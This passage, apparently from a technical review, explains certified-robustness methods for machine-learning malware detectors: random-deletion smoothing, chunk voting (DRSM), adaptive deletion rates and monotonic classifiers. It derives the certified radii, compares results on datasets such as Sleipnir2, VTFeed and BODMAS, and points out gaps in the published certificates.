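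Let ν be the share of votes that the verdict needs. The verdict stands as long as μ − 1 + p^r ≥ ν, or p^r ≥ 1 + ν − μ. Taking logarithms reverses the inequality, since log p is negative, and the certified radius is

**r = ⌊log(1 + ν − μ) / log p⌋,**

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. At p = 99.5% and ν = 0.5, a unanimous vote of 4,000 copies gives log(0.50075) / log(0.995) = 137.98, so the radius is 137 bytes. If the lower bound on μ is 0.90, the radius is 101 bytes, and if it is 0.75, the radius is 57.

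No tighter formula can hold for every file and every base classifier. Suppose that r bytes of x have the value 7, which occurs nowhere else in the file, and the attacker changes them all to 9, which did not occur in the file before. A base classifier could vote "malicious" on any copy that contains a 7 and "benign" on any copy that contains a 9. The share of "malicious" votes would then fall by exactly 1 − p^r. Most programs contain every byte value many times, so the real drop may be smaller, but Huang and colleagues do not see how to compute a tight certificate in reasonable time.

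### Attackers who only insert or only delete

If the attacker can only insert or only delete bytes, the radius is larger.

An attacker who inserts a bytes into x leaves all of x in place. With probability p^a, a random deletion removes every inserted byte, and what remains is an ordinary copy of x. The verdict therefore keeps at least a share p^a × μ of the votes. Setting this equal to ν gives

r = ⌊log(ν / μ) / log p⌋.

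An attacker who removes b bytes leaves a file whose copies are all possible copies of x as well. They are the ones that arise when the deletion happens to remove those b bytes, which has probability p^b. At worst, all the votes against the verdict, a share 1 − μ, fall among these copies. The share of votes against the verdict in the shorter file is then at most (1 − μ) / p^b. This has to stay at or below 1 − ν, so

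r = ⌊log((1 − μ) / (1 − ν)) / log p⌋.

With p = 99.5% and ν = 0.5, the radii in bytes are as follows.

| Lower bound on μ | Any mix of edits | Attacker only inserts | Attacker only deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99925 (4,000 unanimous votes) | 137 | 138 | 1,297 |
| 0.90 | 101 | 117 | 321 |
| 0.75 | 57 | 80 | 138 |

Huang and colleagues define the neighbourhood of x by the edits that turn the altered file back into x, so their labels for these formulas are the reverse of the attacker's edits. Their row for insertions gives the radius against an attacker who deletes bytes from x, and their row for deletions gives the radius against one who inserts bytes.

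The labels match the attacker's actions if x is the altered file the scanner received. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) uses this reading when it extends the method to text classifiers with more than two classes. If the vote on a received file is unanimous, the scanner can rule out that an attacker changed the verdict by inserting up to 1,297 bytes. The figure of 138 applies when a scanner certifies a clean file against future insertions.

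### A ceiling set by the deletion rate

The radius is largest when μ = 1, where the formula gives log(ν) / log(p), or 138 bytes for p = 99.5% and ν = 0.5. Drawing more copies barely increases the radius, and about 4,230 unanimous votes would be enough to reach the 138-byte maximum.

The limit depends on how often a copy contains an altered byte. With 137 substituted bytes, the chance that a copy contains none of them is 0.995^137, or about 0.503, so the attacker can influence just under half of the votes. With 139 substituted bytes, the chance falls to 0.498, so a majority of copies contain at least one altered byte and the certificate fails no matter how confident the detector was.

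At high deletion rates, the ceiling is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. It does not depend on the size of the file or how good the base classifier is.

In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, the median radius is at or just below the ceiling at every deletion rate. A median of 137 bytes means that, for at least half of the test files, at most about 6 of the 4,000 votes went against the verdict. Improving the base classifier could hardly raise this median, so the median radius mostly reflects the deletion rate the designers chose. Accuracy is a better measure of the detector's quality.

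Under the same formula, certifying a larger radius means deleting more of each file. One evasion method in their tests, which moves code around, changed a median of 17.2 KB per file. To certify that many edits by majority vote, the detector could keep only about 1 byte in 25,000, or about ten bytes of a 250 KB file. Probably no classifier could recognise malware from so few scattered bytes.

### Accuracy and radius on two datasets

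Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on two collections of Windows programs. Sleipnir2 has 34,565 malicious files from VirusShare, a public malware repository, and 34,959 benign files that they extracted from a Windows 7 machine with over 300 software packages. VTFeed has 139,171 malicious and 139,145 benign files, sampled over two weeks in 2020 from the live feed of VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with dozens of antivirus products. A VTFeed file counts as malicious if at least 40 of 68 products flagged it and as benign if none did. The dataset excludes files that 1 to 39 products flagged.

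| Dataset | Deletion rate | Clean accuracy | Median radius (ceiling), bytes | Median radius as share of file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | No smoothing | 98.9% | – | – |
| Sleipnir2 | 90% | 97.1% | 6 (6) | 0.0023% |
| Sleipnir2 | 95% | 97.8% | 13 (13) | 0.0052% |
| Sleipnir2 | 97% | 97.4% | 22 (22) | 0.0093% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 (68) | 0.0262% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 (138) | 0.0555% |
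| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 (692) | 0.2269% |
| VTFeed | No smoothing | 98.9% | – | – |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 (22) | 0.0045% |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 (68) | 0.0122% |

On Sleipnir2, accuracy hardly changes until the deletion rate passes 99.5%. At a rate of 99.5%, certified accuracy is still 91% at a radius of 128 bytes, but it is zero at 139 bytes because no file can have a certified radius above 138.

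RS-Del lowers clean accuracy from 98.9% to 96.5%, and nearly all of the drop comes from missed malware. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the undefended MalConv misses 1.8% of malicious files and RS-Del misses 6.8%. Huang and colleagues set that false positive rate using the test files, which nobody can do in actual use, so the rate on new files could differ.

The VTFeed results are considerably weaker. At the setting that gives a radius of 68 bytes, accuracy is 86.9% with a false positive rate of 0.5%, so the detector misses roughly a quarter of the malware. VTFeed probably reflects practice better than Sleipnir2 because its malicious and benign files come from the same feed. In Sleipnir2 they come from different sources, and a classifier can learn differences unrelated to whether a file is malicious. Even VTFeed leaves out the files on which antivirus products disagreed, which are presumably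 the hardest to classify.

Huang and colleagues have no VTFeed result at 99.5%. They ran fewer experiments with that dataset because its terms of use kept it off the computing cluster. The best-known figures for RS-Del, a median radius of 137 bytes and a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes, therefore come only from the easier dataset.

A detector can still work after 99% or more of each file is deleted. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because some signals survive deletion, such as the size of the file or the frequency of each byte value, and others occur in many places. They also point out that the 1,000 copies together include almost all of the file. This is true at a deletion rate of 99.5%, where fewer than 1% of the bytes are missing from every copy, but at 99.9% about 37% are.

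The 500-byte minimum length of training copies may also contribute to the poor result at a deletion rate of 99.9%. If the radius of 137 bytes is 0.0555% of a typical Sleipnir2 file, the file has about 250,000 bytes. Deleting 99.9% of them leaves about 250 bytes, half the length of the shortest copies the base classifier was trained on.

On Sleipnir2, RS-Del also had higher certified accuracy than ablation at every radius when the two methods hid the same share of bytes, even though its certificate covers more kinds of edits. The mathematics explains almost none of this advantage, because the chance that a copy contains no altered byte is nearly the same for both methods. For a file of 250,000 bytes with 137 altered, at a rate of 99.5%, that chance is 0.5032 with deletion and 0.5031 with ablation.

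The more likely cause is training, because when 99% of the input is the same "masked" symbol, that symbol dominates the learning signal. The ablation model converged more slowly and to a worse result. *CERT-ED* reports a similar pattern in text, where deletion beat a masking method on all of the five datasets except the one with the shortest texts.

### Favouring the malicious class

Attackers mainly try to change the verdicts on malicious files, so a designer may prefer larger radii for those and accept smaller ones for benign files. RS-Del allows this by changing ν, the share of votes required for each verdict. If a file counts as malicious when at least 5% of its copies vote that way, ν is 0.05 for a malicious verdict and 0.95 for a benign one. At p = 99.5%, the largest possible radii become log(0.05) / log(0.995) = 597 bytes for malicious verdicts and log(0.95) / log(0.995) = 10 bytes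 for benign ones.

On its own, this change would produce many false positives. To compensate, Huang and colleagues raised the score the base classifier needs to vote "malicious" on an individual copy. The false positive rate stayed at 0.5% throughout, and the share of missed malware barely changed.

| Votes needed for a malicious verdict | Missed malware | Median radius, malicious (ceiling) | Median radius, benign (ceiling) |
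|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.8% | 137 (138) | 137 (138) |
| 10% | 6.8% | 455 (459) | 20 (21) |
| 5% | 6.6% | 578 (597) | 10 (10) |
| 1% | 7.1% | 582 (918) | 1 (2) |
| 0.5% | 6.9% | 506 (1,057) | 0 (0) |

Lowering the threshold from 50% to 5% roughly quadruples the malicious radius. Below 5%, the maximum possible radius keeps rising, but the median radius stalls and then falls. The radii imply that the lower bound on the malicious vote for the median malicious file is about 99.5% at the 5% threshold, 96% at 1% and 93% at 0.5%. Below 5%, the base classifier is so strict that its votes on real malware are no longer almost unanimous.

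A threshold near 5% gives a larger certified radius than a simple majority for malicious files that the detector flags in their original form, so it looks like a much better choice for detecting malware. However, when a scanner using this threshold classifies an unknown file as benign, it can certify that result against edits of only about 10 bytes.

### Deleting whole instructions

The proof works for any sequence of symbols, so a symbol can be longer than one byte. Huang and colleagues also ran RS-Del on machine instructions, which they identified using the disassembler Ghidra. In this version, RS-Del keeps or deletes each instruction as a whole. It still treats bytes outside instructions, such as those in headers and data, individually.

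The radii are almost the same as before because they depend on the deletion rate, not on the size of the symbols. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the median radius is again 137, now counted in instructions and single non-code bytes, and clean accuracy rises from 96.5% to 96.8%. At 99.9%, accuracy rises more, from 83.7% to 86.1%.

The radius of 137 does not necessarily cover 137 single-byte edits, because instruction boundaries can shift. Certification also took about twice as long as with bytes.

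### Computing cost

At a deletion rate of 95%, certifying the 13,904 test files of Sleipnir2 took 65 hours of machine time, or about 17 seconds per file. Ablation took 210 hours on the same files, and the undefended MalConv classified them in 5 minutes. On VTFeed, whose files are larger, certification at a deletion rate of 97% took 500 hours, or about 65 seconds per file. Training time on Sleipnir2 increased by a smaller factor, from 22 hours for the undefended model to 39 hours.

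Most of this time goes into making the copies. For a 1 MB file at a deletion rate of 99%, making 1,000 copies took 8.8 seconds on an ordinary processor, while running the base classifier on them took 0.04 seconds on a graphics card. Huang and colleagues describe their implementation as unoptimised.

A program can avoid making a separate random decision for each byte by first drawing the number of bytes to keep from the binomial distribution and then picking that many positions at random. The copies follow exactly the same distribution, but the program picks about 10,000 positions per copy instead of making a million decisions. With a larger base classifier, running the model would take up more of the total time, since each certificate still needs 5,000 runs.

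### Adapting the deletion rate to the file

A fixed deletion rate affects short and long files very differently. At 99.5%, a 10,000-byte program shrinks to about 50 bytes, which is very little to classify. A 2-million-byte program keeps about 10,000 bytes and could probably lose more without making classification less accurate.

*AdaptDel* varies the deletion rate with the input length n. In its basic form, the rate is 1 − k/n, with a lower limit for short inputs, so about k symbols remain from every long input. A variant called AdaptDel+ groups inputs by length and searches for the best k in each group.

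The proof becomes harder because an attacker who inserts or deletes bytes also changes the deletion rate. The ratio between the probabilities of two paired deletions then depends on how many bytes survive. *AdaptDel* therefore groups the paired deletions by the number of surviving bytes and looks for the worst way to distribute the votes among the groups. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one picks items with given weights and values. A deletion's weight is its probability under the original input, and its value is its probability under the altered input. The worst case consists of the deletions with the least value per unit of weight, added until they account for the known votes.

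On a dataset of spam and ordinary emails, the mean radius rose from 5.03 words with a fixed deletion rate of 90% to 6.25 with AdaptDel and 12.35 with AdaptDel+. Accuracy fell from 97.81% to 97.73% with AdaptDel and 96.93% with AdaptDel+.

*AdaptDel* reports no experiments on malware, although programs vary in length far more than emails do. If a detector kept about 1,250 bytes of every file, the ceiling on the certified radius for a file of 2 million bytes would rise from 138 to about 1,100 substitutions. It is unknown whether the detector would stay accurate, or how long certification would take, since the search for the radius has to check many combinations of edits. By the paper's loose estimate, the work grows with the fourth power of the radius, so it is negligible for a radius of 6 words but comes to about 350 million steps for 137 bytes.

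### The search for better certificates

At a fixed deletion rate, *AdaptDel* gives almost the same bound as RS-Del, with a difference typically below 10^−7. Its gains come from choosing better deletion rates, not from a tighter proof.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* instead reduces computation by weakening the guarantee. It replaces the thousands of votes behind a certificate with a test that runs the model once, and uses a set of sample inputs to determine how strict the test must be. In an experiment on photographs, full smoothing certified 70.06% of the images with 2,000 runs each. The single-run test certified 56.11% with 51 runs each, 50 for the verdict and one for the test.

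The new guarantee is an average over inputs. In that experiment, at most 5% of future inputs should pass the test even though an attacker has changed their verdict. This is a poor fit for malware detection because malicious files may make up far less than 5% of the files scanned, so the test could wrongly approve every altered malicious file and still meet its guarantee. The guarantee also requires new files to resemble the sample, but malware changes over time.

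In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) certify convolutional networks, the type to which MalConv belongs, without random copies. They calculate how far a single edit can move the network's score, then train the network to keep that effect small. A certificate takes only one run of the model, and the method is about 10,000 times faster than earlier ones. However, the radii are tiny. On a dataset of news articles, 38.80% of texts had a correct and certified verdict at one edit, and 13.93% at two.

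## Certifying against one altered block by voting over pieces of the file

Random deletion certifies at most 138 substituted bytes at the settings where it still classifies well. An attacker who appends a block to a file can easily change more bytes than that, but the changed bytes all lie in one place, so if a detector classifies the file in pieces, most of the pieces are unaltered. De-randomized smoothing bases its certificate on this. The detector cuts the file into chunks, runs the base classifier on each chunk separately and takes the majority vote as the verdict. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the method for images in which an attacker controls one small square.

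### How many votes a patch can change

A patch is one contiguous block of bytes that an attacker overwrites. Let p be its length and z the length of a chunk. A patch that starts exactly where a chunk starts touches ⌈p/z⌉ chunks, where the half-brackets mean rounding up. If it starts partway through a chunk, it can spill over into one more. It therefore touches at most

**Δ = ⌈p/z⌉ + 1**

chunks. With 512-byte chunks, a patch of 1,000 bytes touches two chunks if it starts at the beginning of one. If it starts 100 bytes before the end of a chunk, it covers those 100 bytes, all 512 bytes of the next chunk and 388 bytes of the one after, so it touches three.

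The other chunks are the same as before, so the base classifier gives them the same votes. In the worst case, all Δ altered chunks had voted malicious and now vote benign, which shrinks the margin by 2Δ. Write n_m and n_b for the numbers of malicious and benign votes. If a tie counts as malicious, a malicious verdict stands as long as

**n_m ≥ n_b + 2Δ.**

A benign verdict requires a strict inequality, n_b > n_m + 2Δ, because a tie would overturn it. Saha and colleagues use this rule in DRSM, and Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) use it too. Their paper, *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, extends a certificate that Gibert, Zizzo and Le published in 2023.

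The formula for Δ sometimes gives one chunk more than necessary. For a square patch of m × m pixels and blocks of s × s pixels, Levine and Feizi count at most (⌈(m − 1)/s⌉ + 1)² blocks. The equivalent for a file is ⌈(p − 1)/z⌉ + 1. The two file formulas differ only when p is one more than a multiple of z. This includes p = 1, where the formula for Δ gives two chunks even though a single byte always lies in one.

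The method is called "de-randomized" because it uses no sampling. A file of 100,000 bytes has only 196 chunks of 512 bytes, so the detector can count every vote and the certificate holds with certainty. The certificate also requires no extra votes, because the votes that decide the verdict also determine the margin.

### One block or many single bytes

Suppose all 196 chunks of the 100,000-byte file vote malicious. The verdict stands as long as 2Δ is at most 196, so an attacker can alter up to 98 chunks without changing it. A single patch can then be 97 × 512 = 49,664 bytes long (49,665 by the exact count), which is almost half of the file.

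Suppose the attacker instead changes single bytes, each in a different chunk. After 98 such changes, the vote could be tied at 98 to 98, and the verdict would still be malicious. One more could make the vote 97 to 99 and change the verdict. With a unanimous original vote, the detector therefore withstands 49,664 altered bytes in one block, but only 98 if the attacker can place them anywhere.

For several patches, Gibert and colleagues add up the counts:

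Δ = Σ (⌈p_i/z⌉ + 1),

where p_i is the length of the i-th patch. If each patch is a single byte, this formula counts two chunks for each and certifies only 49 of them. A designer who wants a certificate against scattered changes should use the exact count, which doubles the result at no cost.

The number of scattered overwritten bytes that chunk voting can certify against grows with the file size, whereas the limit for random deletion depends only on the deletion rate. A file of 1,000,000 bytes has 1,954 chunks, and if they all agree, overwriting up to 977 bytes anywhere in the file cannot change the verdict. Chunk voting can therefore certify against more scattered substitutions than random deletion can if the file is large and the vote is lopsided. Halving the chunk length z would raise the limit further by roughly doubling the number of votes, but only if the base classifier can still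 recognise malware in the smaller chunks.

Random deletion has a clear advantage over voting on chunks when the attacker inserts bytes, because its certificate counts each inserted byte as one edit regardless of position. With chunks, the effect of an insertion depends on where the bytes go.

### Appended bytes and a missing vote

Bytes added at the end of a file mostly form new chunks. A new chunk that votes benign adds one vote to the benign side without taking one from the malicious side, so it reduces the margin by one instead of two. Gibert and colleagues therefore ask for a smaller margin against an appended block of p bytes:

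n_m ≥ n_b + Δ, with Δ = ⌈p/z⌉ + 1 as before.

This is correct, with one vote to spare, if the length of the original file is an exact multiple of z. Otherwise the last chunk is only partly filled, and the first appended bytes go into it. That chunk may then switch from malicious to benign, which shrinks the margin by two votes. In total, the benign count can rise by Δ while the malicious count falls by one, so the margin can shrink by Δ + 1, one vote more than the condition allows for.

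The certificate can fail, for example, for a file of 1,535 bytes whose three chunks, of 512, 512 and 511 bytes, all vote malicious. For an appended block of 1,024 bytes, Δ is 3, so the condition holds (3 ≥ 0 + 3) and the file is certified. But the first new byte fills the third chunk, and the other 1,023 form two more. If the third chunk and the two new ones now vote benign, the file is classified as benign by 3 votes to 2.

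The safe condition is

**n_m ≥ n_b + ⌈p/z⌉ + 2.**

For a 100,000-byte file whose chunks are all classified the same way, this correction reduces the longest certified append from 99,840 to 99,328 bytes. That would hardly change accuracy figures for a whole test set, but it matters to anyone relying on the certificate for a single file. If the attacker adds several blocks in different places, each can flip the vote of one original chunk, so the shortfall can be one vote per block.

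### Inserted bytes and the padding of sections

If an attacker inserts one byte at the front of the 100,000-byte file, the last byte of each full chunk moves into the next chunk, so all 196 chunks change unless the bytes happen to repeat. Each full chunk still contains 511 of its old bytes, so a real classifier would probably vote much as before. But the proof assumes nothing about how the base classifier reacts to a changed chunk, so it has to treat all 196 votes as ones the attacker could change.

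The DRSM certificate covers less than its description suggests. Saha and colleagues say that the attacker may overwrite, append or insert bytes in one contiguous part of the file, but their count of affected windows is valid only when the bytes after that part stay in place. The certificate therefore covers one overwritten block or one appended block, for which the margin of 2Δ is more than large enough, but not an insertion earlier in the file.

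Gibert and colleagues deal with insertions by padding the file before cutting it into chunks. The detector finds the headers and sections and adds zeros to the end of each until its length is a multiple of z, so no chunk contains bytes from two sections. Suppose z is 4,096 and a program has 1,024 bytes of headers, a code section of 10,240 bytes and a data section of 5,120 bytes. These fill one, three and two chunks after padding. If the attacker inserts a new section of 2,560 bytes between code and data, it fills one chunk after padding. The two data chunks move back one place but contain the same bytes as before, so their votes stay the same.

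The proof covers new bytes placed at the end of a section, between sections, in a new section or at the end of the file. It doesn't cover bytes inserted in the middle of a section, which shift everything after them in that section. An attacker who lengthens one function near the start of the code could therefore affect nearly every code chunk.

The proof also assumes that the two files differ only in the inserted bytes. But a new section needs an entry in the section table, and the entries for any sections that have moved need new positions. These small changes fall in the header chunks. If the headers fill two chunks of 512 bytes and both switch their votes to the attacker's class, the margin shrinks by four votes that the condition does not count. To be safe, a designer should add two votes to the required margin for each header chunk.

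A more serious gap is that the padding depends on the section table, which the attacker can alter. Suppose a code section of 204,800 bytes fills exactly 50 chunks of 4,096 bytes, and the attacker changes the table to describe it as two sections, of 10,240 and 194,560 bytes. The detector now adds 2,048 zeros after the first section, which shifts everything after it by half a chunk. Only the first two chunks stay the same, so the other 48 votes could change. The attacker has altered perhaps 100 bytes of the header, for which the patch formula counts two affected chunks. The certificate is supposed to cover broken programs too, so it would be invalid even if Windows would not run the altered file.

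A designer can avoid this by cutting at fixed positions instead of consulting the table, with a chunk length that divides the file alignment. With the default alignment of 512 bytes, 512-byte chunks need no padding between sections, and an inserted block whose length is a multiple of 512 shifts the later chunks without changing them. Insertions of other lengths would remain uncertified, though an attacker who inserts a whole section has to respect the alignment anyway. With chunks of 1,024 bytes or more, alignment alone is not enough, and the guarantee depends on the table.

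### DRSM and its windows

The first version of DRSM appeared in *Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Static Malware Classifiers* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023). It read 250,000 bytes of each file and cut them into chunks, called "windows" in the paper. Against a patch of 20,000 bytes, certified accuracy was 36.04% with windows of 50,000 bytes, 49.03% with windows of 25,000 and 62.32% with windows of 10,000. The model had been trained on the same files, so these figures probably overstate its certified accuracy on new ones, but they do show that accuracy rose as the windows got shorter and the patch stayed the same size. With only four windows, certified accuracy was zero, because a patch can reach two of them and this version did not count ties as malicious.

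The later version reads 2 MB, padding shorter files with zeros, and cuts the result into 4 to 24 windows. In the published code of Saha and colleagues, each window position has its own MalConv, so one network always processes the start of the file and another the end of the 2 MB.

The networks started from a MalConv trained on EMBER, a dataset of 800,000 files from 2017. Saha and colleagues trained them further on VTFeed and PACE. PACE, which they compiled in 2022, has about 15,500 benign programs from download sites such as SourceForge and CNET, and about as many malicious ones from VirusShare. All test files came from PACE. An ordinary MalConv with the same training reached a clean accuracy of 98.61%.

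| Number of windows | Window length | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy for a patch up to one window long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 KB | 98.18% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 256 KB | 97.79% | 40.85% |
| 12 | 171 KB | 95.88% | 46.21% |
| 16 | 128 KB | 93.3% | 49.17% |
| 20 | 102 KB | 91.15% | 52.68% |
| 24 | 85 KB | 90.24% | 53.97% |

More windows give more robustness, but the gain is smaller than it looks in the last column, where each row has a different patch size. The four-window detector certifies 12.2% of files against patches of up to 512 KB, and the 24-window detector certifies 53.97% against patches of up to 85 KB. The differences are smaller when the patch size is the same. At about 256 KB, the 24-window detector certifies 45.1% of files, compared with 40.85% for eight windows. At about 512 KB, it certifies 21.26%, compared with 12.2% for four. Clean accuracy also falls by eight percentage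 points between the first row and the last.

The certified accuracy of the 24-window detector falls steadily as the patch grows. Saha and colleagues report 53.97% at 80 KB, 49.91% at 160 KB, 34.75% at 320 KB, 21.26% at 480 KB, 13.68% at 650 KB, 5.36% at 800 KB and 2.03% at 880 KB, the last budget they give. Elsewhere they give 37 to 64% for a 200 KB patch, which does not fit their tables, where no detector exceeds 53.97% on the test files at any budget.

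### Short files have few votes

Many programs are much shorter than 2 MB and are padded with zeros at the end. Saha and colleagues say that their networks classify this padding more or less at random and that DRSM therefore leaves it out of the vote. A short file then has few votes. With 24 windows, an 80 KB program fits into the first window and has only one vote.

A patch of two or more bytes can always touch two windows, so a malicious file needs a lead of at least four votes and must extend into at least four windows. The file must be longer than 256 KB with 24 windows, 768 KB with eight, and 1.5 MB with four. Even a perfect base classifier could not certify a shorter file. The low certified accuracy of DRSM may therefore have as much to do with the size of the test files as with the quality of the votes.

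Because of the rule for ties, a benign file needs five votes to be certified, so the four-window detector can never certify one. Its certified accuracy of 12.2% must come entirely from malicious files that all four windows classify as malicious. If half of the test files are malicious, as in PACE as a whole, that is about 24% of the malware. Similarly, at 880 KB the 24-window detector can certify only malicious files that receive all 24 votes.

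Short files are a known weakness. In a Princeton senior thesis, *Extending Image-Based Techniques for Certifiably Robust Defense of Malware Classifiers*, Lee (2025) changes DRSM to use its networks better on short files and reports higher clean and certified accuracy than the original.

Using a separate network for each position could also explain some of the loss in clean accuracy. Few programs are long enough to reach the last windows, so the networks for those positions have few real examples to learn from. Saha and colleagues instead attribute the loss to smaller windows being less likely to contain enough malicious features for a reliable vote. Both explanations may be true, but much smaller chunks have worked well elsewhere.

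### Chunks of 512 to 4,096 bytes

Gibert and colleagues use chunks of 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 bytes and a single base classifier for all positions. They train it on one chunk from a random place in each file, so it can classify a chunk from anywhere in a file, and the number of votes grows with file size.

The evaluation used BODMAS, a collection of 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign Windows programs from August 2019 to September 2020, with the newest files reserved for testing. To save computing time, it included only programs of up to 1 MB, which left 77,102 files, or 57% of the collection. With MalConv as the base classifier, clean accuracy was 96.06% for 512-byte chunks and 96.23% for 4,096-byte chunks, compared with 96.96% for an ordinary MalConv.

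The budgets in their results are percentages of the file's length, so a 10% patch is 1,000 bytes in a 10,000-byte file and 100,000 bytes in a 1,000,000-byte file. These are the certified accuracies with MalConv.

| Altered or added bytes, as share of file | Patch, z = 512 | Patch, z = 4,096 | Insertion, z = 512 | Insertion, z = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.36% | 91.96% | 95.83% | 94.30% |
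| 10% | 93.49% | 89.77% | 94.94% | 93.50% |
| 20% | 88.21% | 83.52% | 93.68% | 92.18% |
| 30% | 80.46% | 71.59% | 91.57% | 89.54% |
| 40% | 62.49% | 49.06% | 88.49% | 87.10% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 85.57% | 83.62% |
| 80% | – | – | 65.08% | 58.11% |
| 90% | – | – | 43.06% | 32.04% |
| 100% | – | – | 0% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the formulas. A patch that covers half of a file with n chunks can reach n/2 + 1 of them, so the required lead is n + 2. An insertion as long as the file requires a lead of n + 1. Both leads exceed the total number of votes, so no base classifier can achieve them. The insertion figures also depend on the condition that is one vote short and on the assumption that the attacker doesn't change the headers.

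Shorter chunks generally do better, mostly because they give small files more votes. Gibert and colleagues give the example of a 10,000-byte file, which has only three chunks of 4,096 bytes. A patch that overlaps two of them could change two of the three votes, and so the result. This probably explains why certified accuracy for a 1% patch is more than four percentage points below clean accuracy with 4,096-byte chunks, but less than one point below it with 512-byte chunks.

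The table also shows how one-sided the votes are. To withstand a 40% patch, the correct side must lead by more than 80% of the chunks, so it must hold more than 90% of them. With 512-byte chunks, 62.49% of the test files meet this condition. These files also withstand many scattered substitutions. If a 250,000-byte file withstands a 40% patch, it can lose 197 chunks without changing the result, so it also withstands overwriting any 197 single bytes outside the section table. The median radius of RS-Del was 137 on a different dataset, but it also covers insertions and deletions.

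Such agreement is surprising, because a malicious program normally contains a lot of ordinary code and data. One possible explanation is that many malicious files in the dataset are compressed or encrypted. Almost every chunk of such a file looks random, and a classifier could learn to treat randomness as a sign of malware. It would then produce large certified margins on malicious files, but also false positives on compressed benign ones. Gibert and colleagues do not investigate this. They report accuracy but no false positive rate, so their certified figures can't be compared with those of RS-Del at a fixed false positive rate.

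Small differences between their detectors probably mean little. Another network, AvastConv, with 512-byte chunks, had an accuracy of 86.89% on the validation files and 96.24% on the newer test files. They do not explain this gap of more than nine points. With MalConv, 1,024-byte chunks gave lower clean accuracy than either 512-byte or 2,048-byte chunks.

### Accuracy and speed on the same data

DRSM and the detectors of Gibert and colleagues were tested on different files, so their clean accuracies are hard to compare. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 detectors on the same random 80% of 749,986 programs from the EMBER dataset. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of malware found with the share of alarms that are correct.

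| Base classifier | Whole file | Chunks of fixed length | Fixed number of chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| NGramConv | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| BBDnn | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| AvastStyleConv | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Three of the four networks score lower when they vote over chunks. The fourth, AvastStyleConv, improves, but its ordinary version scored so poorly that its training may have gone wrong. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the ordinary detectors were set to a false positive rate of 1% while the chunk-based ones kept a plain majority vote. Ponte and colleagues feared that any adjustment might interfere with the certificate. However, a designer can adjust the detector without affecting the certificate by raising the score a chunk must reach before it votes malicious and then counting the votes as before, as Huang and colleagues did for random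 deletion.

Saha and colleagues point to a cause of lost accuracy that such tuning would not remove. A majority vote weights every chunk equally, although the headers usually reveal more about a program than a stretch of its data. Giving the header chunks extra votes would reflect this, but an attacker who altered them would also gain more votes, so the certificate would have to subtract the larger weight.

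Chunk voting is fast. On an ordinary processor, Gibert and colleagues measured 0.054 seconds per file for MalConv with 512-byte chunks, compared with 0.013 seconds for MalConv on the whole file and 0.274 seconds for random deletion with only 20 copies. In *EXE-Bench*, chunk voting with MalConv was slightly faster than MalConv on the whole file, perhaps because it used fewer and longer chunks. The same votes provide the certificate, so a scanner could compute one for every file it checks.

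*EXE-Bench* also includes detectors whose chunk length is a percentage of the file, such as 10%. This gives short and long programs similar numbers of votes, but it makes appended bytes harder to certify. Adding 1,000 bytes to a 100,000-byte file lengthens each chunk from 10,000 to 10,100 bytes, which moves the boundaries and changes every chunk. The patch certificate still holds for non-overlapping chunks, because overwriting bytes doesn't change the file's length. DRSM avoids the problem by dividing a fixed 2 MB instead of the actual file.

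No chunk length lets a plain majority vote withstand a patch that covers more than half of the file. For larger changes, Lee adapted PatchCleanser, an image defence that hides one region at a time and classifies what remains. If one of the hidden regions covers the whole patch, the classifier receives only original content, however large the patch is. Lee reports that this detector certifies some files against changes too large for the improved DRSM, but has lower clean accuracy.

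## Certifying in units other than bytes

An attacker can append any number of bytes to a program, so a certificate with a byte limit never covers every altered file. Huang and colleagues also count edits in whole instructions instead of bytes, but the certificate still has a limit. The alternative is to restrict the detector so that added content can only make a file look more malicious, which means no amount of it can hide malware.

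### Scores that additions can only raise

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built a detector of this kind for Windows programs. They describe a file by a list of features x = (x_1, …, x_d) and write x ≤ x′ if no feature is lower in x′ than in x. A classifier f is monotone if x ≤ x′ always implies f(x) ≤ f(x′). Let f be 1 for malicious and 0 for benign, and suppose the detector flags x, so f(x) = 1. The proof then takes two lines:

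1. The attacker's changes can only raise features, so x ≤ x′.
2. Since f is monotone, f(x′) ≥ f(x) = 1, and the detector still flags the altered file.

The guarantee has no radius and needs no random copies. It protects only malicious verdicts and covers every file the detector flags, including files nobody has seen yet.

The difficult part is finding features that an attacker can't easily decrease. Incer and colleagues went through 13 categories of features from an earlier detector and examined whether an attacker could easily raise or lower each feature. They kept all or part of eight categories and rebuilt several features so that easy changes can only increase them.

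| Cheap change | Feature that it cannot lower |
|---|---|
| Removing a digital signature | 1 if a given trusted signer has *not* signed the file |
| Switching to another packer (a tool that hides a program's contents) | 1 if the file uses any packer |
| Loading a library while running instead of listing it in the file | 1 if the program uses the library either way |
| Reading or writing extra files | 1 if the number of operations is at least 2, 4, 8 and so on |

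They dropped features that an attacker can change in both directions, such as header metadata and the network addresses a program contacts. Many of the remaining features come from sandbox runs, so the detector is not purely static. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same principle to execution logs, where new lines can only raise the probability that a file is malicious.

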